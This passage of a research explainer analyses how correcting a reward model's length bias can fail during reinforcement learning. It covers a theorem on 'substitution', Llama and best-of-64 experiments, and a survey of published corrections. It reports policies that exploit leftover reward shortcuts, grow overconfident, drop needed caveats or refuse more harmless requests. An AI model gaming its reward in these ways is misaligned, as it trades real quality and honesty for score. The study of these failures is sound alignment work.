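Errors in the edits limit the method. Its automatic checks compare numbers, negations, word overlap and length, so a rewrite could change "often" to "always" and still pass. In simulations where some edits also changed quality, the estimated nuisance direction was wrong even with unlimited data. The correction then removed some of the credit for quality, and a larger α removed more of it.

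## What happens when a model is trained against the corrected score

Developers usually fit a correction to a fixed set of responses, the audit data, and check it on similar responses. During reinforcement learning, the model being trained, called the policy, writes more of whatever the corrected score rewards, so the mix of length, content and style in its responses drifts away from the mix in the audit data.

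### How the estimate goes out of date

In the running example with an interaction, 100 extra tokens add an undeserved 0.20 to the score at the baseline content and 0.30 when the response has one more unit of content. A developer who measures the shortcut on baseline responses will subtract 0.20 per 100 tokens. If training then raises the content by one unit, the correction will leave an undeserved 0.10 per 100 extra tokens, even though neither the evaluator nor the correction has changed.

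A small leftover reward can have a large effect. The usual training objective rewards the policy for its score and charges it for moving away from the starting model. The policy that does best under this objective is

π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) × exp(S(x, y) / β),

where π₀ is the starting model, y is a response to instruction x, and β sets the size of the charge. With β = 0.05, a leftover advantage of 0.10 multiplies the odds of the longer response by about 7.4.

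Li, Li and colleagues (2026) observed this kind of drift in *Unlocking the Critic*. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, using as the only reward the score from a critic, a network that predicts whether a solution will turn out to be correct. Among solutions to the same problem with the same outcome, the critic gave longer ones lower scores (correlation −0.43). A policy trained on the raw score stopped reasoning. The researchers then subtracted an offset for each length band, estimated separately for correct and incorrect solutions. A policy trained on this corrected score could still exploit any remaining dependence on length, and the strength of the correction determined which way it drifted.

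The drift stopped when Li and colleagues replaced the corrected score with a reward of 1 above a threshold and 0 below it, because a response above the threshold gains nothing from a higher score. This reward suits problems with right and wrong answers, but in open-ended writing it would also discard the difference between an adequate response and an excellent one.

### Removing one feature from a score

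A correction for length can also change other features of the responses. *Reward Bias Substitution* analyzes this for a score S and a list of measured features φ₁, …, φ_K, such as length, confidence and flattery. The score's linear reliance on the features is the set of coefficients from regressing the score on all of them in the audit data:

g = (E[φφᵀ])⁻¹ E[φS].

The basic correction for feature i subtracts its term:

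corrected S = S − gᵢφᵢ.

Repeating the regression on the same data with the corrected score gives a coefficient of exactly zero for feature i and leaves the other coefficients unchanged. A developer who checks the correction this way will therefore always find that it worked.

The paper compares the policy trained on the corrected score with the policy trained on the original score. It classifies the result by how the true reward (the quality the developer wants) changed and by whether any other spurious feature changed. A feature is spurious if changing it while holding the other features fixed doesn't affect the true reward.

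| True reward | Other spurious features unchanged | Another spurious feature changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

The same correction method can also belong in different cells depending on the audit data it is fitted to, such as human preferences or an LLM judge's preferences.

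### Why audit data cannot show the outcome

The paper's main theorem is that no score computed on the audit data can distinguish between success, contaminated success, substitution and overcorrection, even if the developer knows the true reward of every audit response. The proof constructs four cases with identical audit data, scores and corrections but different starting models.

The construction has three features, which we can think of as length (φ₁), confidence (φ₂) and accuracy (φ₃). The score is φ₁ + φ₂ + φ₃, the true reward is φ₃, and the correction removes φ₁. The features are uncorrelated in the audit data, but in the starting model's own responses length has correlation ρ₁₂ with confidence and ρ₁₃ with accuracy. Each feature is normally distributed with a variance of 1. In this setting, removing length from the score changes the trained policy's average confidence by −ρ₁₂/β and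 its average accuracy by −ρ₁₃/β. With β = 1, the four cases are:

| ρ₁₂ | ρ₁₃ | Change in confidence | Change in accuracy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.5 | −0.25 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

In the third case, the policy's responses become both shorter and less confident. This counts as "substitution" because the definition includes any change in another spurious feature, even a decrease, but the name is odd here. It would fit better if length and confidence were negatively correlated, as they might be when hedging adds words, because confidence would then rise as responses got shorter.

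The theorem depends on the audit data differing from the starting model's responses. If the audit responses come from the starting model and β is known, a developer can weight each response by exp(S/β) to estimate what the trained policy will do. The estimate becomes unreliable when training favors responses that the starting model rarely writes.

Despite the theorem, a good audit score is still evidence that a correction will work, though it can't rule out the bad outcomes. In an experiment by Wen and colleagues (2025), which the paper cites, the accuracy of ten reward models on a standard benchmark had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the quality of the responses they selected and 0.61 with the quality of policies trained on them.

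### A length penalty in practice

To look for substitution in a real model, *Reward Bias Substitution* trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with reinforcement learning against an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model. The training reward was

reward model's score − λ × (number of tokens / 100),

with λ set to 0, 4 or 8. Each setting had four runs with different random seeds, and each run lasted 600 steps. The researchers then tested the policies on multiple-choice questions (MMLU) and on 1,000 trivia questions (TriviaQA), for which the policy wrote its own answer and stated how likely it was to be right.

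| | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (AUROC) | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |

The penalty shortened the responses as intended, but with λ = 8 the policy was less accurate on trivia and slightly more confident. Training without the penalty had neither effect, so the penalty was responsible. The size of the drop in accuracy is uncertain, since the 95% confidence interval for TriviaQA accuracy at λ = 8 runs from 0.29 to 0.52. At λ = 4, the changes in accuracy and confidence were too small to detect reliably with four runs.

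The paper interprets this as harmful substitution, in which training pushed the policy toward confidence instead of length. It argues that a length penalty discourages hedging and that reward models tend to give confident wording higher scores. The evidence for this interpretation is weaker than the evidence that the penalty did harm. The gap between average confidence and accuracy grew from 0.24 to 0.43, but 0.15 of that 0.19 increase came from lower accuracy and only 0.04 from higher confidence. The researchers did not test whether the reward model's higher scores for confident wording caused the change, and the penalty may have reduced accuracy in some other way.

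The penalties were also round numbers rather than estimates of the reward model's length shortcut. The experiment shows that a length penalty can do harm that a multiple-choice test doesn't detect, but it doesn't show that an accurately measured correction would do the same.

### Corrections that pass the audit

A second experiment tested two published corrections on five reward models. Huang and colleagues (2025) fit a smooth curve of reward against length and subtract it from the reward. *One Bias After Another* uses a probe to remove a direction from the reward model's internal state. The experiment used each reward model to select the best of 64 responses to every instruction, as a substitute for training that takes less compute.

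On AlpacaEval's instructions, subtracting the curve cut the average size of the correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037 when all responses were pooled. But among responses to the same instruction, it rose from 0.103 to 0.116. On school mathematics problems, it rose from 0.076 to 0.096.

The two measures can disagree because the overall correlation includes differences between instructions. Suppose a reward model gives high scores to all essays and low scores to all one-line answers, but length has no effect on its scores among responses to the same instruction. Reward and length will be correlated overall, and subtracting the curve will introduce a penalty on longer responses to the same instruction. Selection and training compare only responses to the same instruction, so this penalty will affect both.

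The results varied by reward model. With the curve subtracted, the selected responses' length-controlled win rate against the uncorrected model's selections was significantly below 50% for two reward models and above 50% for two. For one of these models, accuracy on the mathematics problems fell from 71.5% to 67.9%. The probe did better, with win rates above 50% for four of the five models and 46.2% for the fifth. These win rates measure quality imperfectly, since the length-controlled metric can itself remove credit for content.

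The paper also surveyed 30 published works on correcting reward models or preference training:

- five had a setting in which true reward fell, two of them only in the experiment just described;
- twelve reported better results after training or selection, but did not measure enough other features to rule out substitution;
- thirteen did not isolate the correction's effect on the quality of the optimized responses.

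None of the 30 corrections met the paper's standard for certifying success, and no study measured the optimized policy's confidence. These results reflect missing measurements and do not show that the corrections failed. Crome, which trains on answers edited along causal rubrics, came closer than most. Training on its rewards raised the length-controlled win rate from 52.4% to 59.9% while responses became slightly shorter. When its reward model selected responses, refusals of harmless requests rose by 0.1 to 0.7 percentage points.

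### Subtracting a feature and subtracting a path

*Reward Bias Substitution* notes that length mediates several mechanisms at once. A response may be longer because it is more complete, because the model is unsure and hedges, or because it explains a disagreement with the user. Eight models wrote 14,375 responses to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. After adjustment for the model and the post, responses that endorsed the person's behavior were 124.5 characters shorter on average than those that did not.

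Subtracting length as a feature is therefore the same as removing the path L → S only when the regression includes everything else that connects length to the score. In the running example without an interaction, a regression on length alone gives a coefficient of 0.5, so the correction also removes credit for content, as AlpacaEval's does in Graph A. If the regression also includes a good measure of content that varies separately from length, the coefficient on length is 0.2 and the correction removes only the shortcut.

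The theorem applies even to an exact path-specific correction. In the proof, the score is a simple sum, so the coefficient on length is the direct effect of length, and the correction removes exactly that path. The four outcomes still occur because they depend on what else changes when the policy stops optimizing for length.

For example, suppose a caveat adds 20 tokens, which raise the score by 0.04 through the length shortcut, and the evaluator deducts 0.10 because the answer sounds unsure. The caveat then lowers the score by 0.06. Removing exactly the shortcut's effect increases this penalty to 0.10, and subtracting the full 0.5 per 100 tokens increases it to 0.16. Either way, training gives the policy a stronger incentive to drop a caveat that the reader may need, because the length shortcut had been offsetting part of the evaluator's bias against hedging.

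Training on the corrected score can produce lower true reward than training on the original score, even when the correction is perfect. In the theorem's setting without confidence, the original score is φ₁ + φ₃ and the correction leaves φ₃, which is the true reward. If length and accuracy have a correlation of 0.5 and β = 1, average accuracy is 1.5 after training on the original score and 1.0 after training on the corrected one. Under the classification, this counts as overcorrection. But training on the original score also moves the policy further from the starting model. Lowering β to 2/3 for the corrected score brings average accuracy back to 1.5, and the policy's KL divergence from the starting model is still 25% lower than with the original score. A fair comparison should therefore also include policies that have moved equally far.

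In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) propose a related training objective, which computes the reward as if a chosen variable had the value it would have had under a default action. For length, this means scoring each response's content as if the response had a default length. The policy then has no incentive to use length to raise its score, but its responses may still get longer as a side effect of adding content. Farquhar and colleagues warn that the method is safe only if such side effects are unlikely to be harmful, and that proving this is an open problem. The method also needs a causal model of how actions affect the reward.

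Measuring a path requires information that preference data does not contain. Edits that change only length can show the direct effect of length on the score, and correctness labels can show whether longer responses score differently when the outcome is the same, as in the mathematics experiment. To learn what training did, the developer needs to edit and label responses from the trained policy, because edits of the audit responses would only measure the shortcut as it was before training.

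### Testing the optimized policy

The paper proves that data from the policies trained on the original and corrected scores are enough to identify the outcome, provided that the developer can measure true reward and every relevant spurious feature. This follows almost directly from how it defines the outcomes. It recommends the following test:

- Optimize against both scores from the same starting model, with a short training run or by selecting the best of many responses.
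- Measure the change in correctness or quality, and in at least length, confidence and sycophancy.
- Repeat the test with a second starting model from a different family.
- Report how widely the scores vary before and after the correction, because halving every score has the same effect on training as doubling β.
- If quality does not improve, try removing only part of the feature. If some partial correction beats the original score, the full correction was too strong. If none does, it probably removed something useful.

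Repeating the test takes much more compute than running a benchmark. Two scores, two starting models and four seeds require 16 training runs, and each partial correction adds eight more. Selecting the best of 64 responses takes less compute, but it can only choose among responses the starting model already writes, so it may miss behavior that appears during longer training.

The test can detect substitution only in features that someone measures. It compares averages, so it would miss a policy that became overconfident on hard questions and equally underconfident on easy ones. Checking more features also makes it more likely that one will appear to change by chance.

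Measuring quality is the hardest part. A developer who had tested the Llama policies only on MMLU would have concluded that the penalty shortened responses without reducing quality. Open-ended writing may have no answer key, and a judge that shares the reward model's biases will reward the same mistakes. Human raters who check specific claims would be better, though slower. Padding and compressing a sample of the trained policy's responses would then show how much of the length shortcut remains in them.
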